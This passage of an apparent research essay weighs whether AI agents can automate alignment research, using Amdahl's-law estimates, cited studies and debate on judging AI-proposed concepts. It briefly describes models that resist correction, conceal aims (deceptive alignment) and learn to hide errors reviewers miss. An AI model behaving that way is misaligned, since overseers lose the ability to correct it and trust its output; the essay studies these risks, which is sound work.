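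Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. But the studies differed in more than the wording of their problems. Chen's agents got a score after each half-hour of training, while Kirgis's agents had one long project each and no reliable measure of progress. Slow or unclear feedback could hinder agents even when everyone agrees on the concepts. Neither study compared a model before and after RLVR, so they show where agents currently do well but not whether the training reward is responsible.

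### How much a bottleneck could cost

OpenAI's account of its own research is consistent with this division of labour. By mid-August 2026, its research staff's agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but that share is a poor measure of planning's importance, since a decision can take one sentence. OpenAI may also have people make decisions that agents could make.

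OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and limit further progress. Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment project takes 100 days, with 40 for forming the right concepts and 60 for everything else. If AI does everything else twenty times faster, the 60 days shrink to three and the whole project takes 43 days, which is about 2.3 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so it could never be more than 2.5 times faster.

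In general, if concepts take a share c of the time and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With s = 20, it gives:

| Share of time spent forming concepts | Speed-up of the whole project | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 40% | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | 1.43 times |

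Making alignment research 2.3 times faster would be welcome by itself, but the greater worry is that research on making AI more capable could speed up more. If forming concepts takes 10% of the time in capabilities research and 40% in alignment research, capabilities research becomes 6.9 times faster, and its pace relative to alignment research roughly triples. Carlsmith fears a situation like this, in which AI accelerates capabilities research while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

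However, the calculation assumes that faster solving leaves the 40 days unchanged, which is probably wrong because people often find out whether a definition works by using it. Suppose the 40 days consist of trying ten definitions, each taking one day to think of and three days to test by working out its consequences. If AI makes the testing twenty times faster, the ten definitions take 11.5 days. The whole project then takes 14.5 days and is 6.9 times faster, above the calculated limit of 2.5.

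For corrigibility, an agent could search for systems that satisfy a proposed definition but still resist correction. A researcher who gets such a counterexample within an hour can revise the definition the same day. Solving stated problems can also turn up concepts nobody was looking for, as with AlphaEvolve and the hypercubes. But fast counterexamples help only if people can tell when a definition has failed. In the hospital example, they might argue about the counterexample for longer than the agent took to find it.

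Solving problems faster can also create work. If researchers need ten extra days to read and understand what the agents produce, the original project takes 53 days, which is only 1.9 times faster. The 40% figure is a guess and would vary widely between projects. For example, reducing sycophancy on an existing benchmark may need no new concept, while finding one may be most of the work on corrigibility.

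### Whether conceptual skill comes with general ability

The bottleneck would disappear if models became good at forming concepts without being rewarded for it. Before RLVR, they learn from an enormous amount of text, including philosophy and explanations of why people adopted certain definitions. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets people gain philosophical knowledge. It describes a future in which upgraded versions of current models make competent philosophical decisions.

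In 2025, Carlsmith wrote that the best models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he expects advanced AI to have this ability largely by default, and worries more about whether AI systems will be disposed to use it as people would want. But outperforming undergraduates is weak evidence that a model can form a concept the field lacks, since good philosophy essays seldom introduce one.

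Developers could also train models on work with clear scores until their general ability carries over to work without clear scores. Carlsmith considers this possible but notes that it may require much more powerful systems, which would be more dangerous if they had hidden aims. He suggests training a model on the easiest problems and testing it on somewhat harder ones that people can still check, which would give evidence about how far skills carry over to problems too hard to check.

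This works best if the hardest problems are the same kind as the others. The *OMEGA* experiments give reason to doubt that they are, because training helped little on problems that needed a different approach. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, add that developers would have to predict how well skills transfer to the alignment tasks that matter most, because they can't measure performance on those tasks directly.

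Commercial incentives might help, since biology and physics also need people and machines that notice when a measurement rests on a wrong assumption. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating such work, and alignment researchers could use the methods they develop. He concedes that these methods may be ready too late if companies automate AI research first. An older forum post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, complained that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning.

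### Whether people can judge concepts they couldn't invent

Most people can follow the colouring proof for the chessboard in a minute, though few would think of it. If good concepts in alignment are also easier to recognize than to think of, models could propose many concepts and people could reward the good ones. Carlsmith offers some support for this, arguing that anyone who believes human researchers could solve alignment by themselves already assumes that they would recognize a solution. He adds that philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers. Still, he considers human judgement of conceptual research weak compared with the record in the sciences.

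The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues may also have been better at judging research than the agents were at doing it. The reviewers kept finding serious flaws that the agents didn't fix. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think human judgement is systematically flawed on many of the tasks that matter. Their example is the aether, a medium nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves must travel through. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments and a better theory. In alignment, a mistaken judgement could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Training on human approval makes this worse, because a model learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and keeps those they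 miss.

A bad concept can also undermine several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if all three rely on the same mistaken definition of deception, that chance could be as high as 10%, because they may fail together. Bowkis and colleagues see combining such related evidence as one of the hardest tasks to supervise. An error in a shared definition is hard to find by checking each test separately, because each may measure exactly what its designer intended.

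Researchers can also judge what a proposal contains more easily than what it lacks. They can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a particular concept is missing, but they have no similar way to confirm that nothing is missing. When a commenter raised this problem on LessWrong, Carlsmith replied that it applies equally to asking a model for better AI architectures. This is a good reply to the claim that alignment is harder than capabilities research, but if he is right, the problem affects both.

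### Starting with the work that people can test

Another commenter, replying on LessWrong to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thought that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. The commenter argued that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by something objective, such as revenue from AI, but have to rely on human judgement for alignment. On this view, training on checkable results would leave conceptual work behind.

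Carlsmith proposes to automate the testable part of alignment research first and use it to improve people's judgement of the rest. His intermediate goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that building one doesn't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, just as developers might build an AI that does physics without doing much new physics themselves.

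In one of his proposed experiments, developers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. The developers compare ways to help the physicists, such as having two models argue opposite sides or breaking the question into smaller ones. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. A method that works in these trials would deserve more trust on questions whose answers nobody knows.

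Chen and colleagues' results make the first part of this plan more plausible than it was in 2025, because agents can now do some testable alignment research with little guidance. The step to conceptual work is less certain, because in both experiments someone already knows the right result or where the mistake is, and Carlsmith admits that such tests are harder to build for fields like philosophy. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that breaking a judgement into smaller ones will be enough, because existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

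Some conceptual questions become testable as models improve. Researchers discussed deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training to conceal other aims, before models were capable enough for useful experiments. Agents could now run many such experiments quickly. This would help researchers study concepts that people have already described, but the experiments wouldn't train models to come up with new ones.
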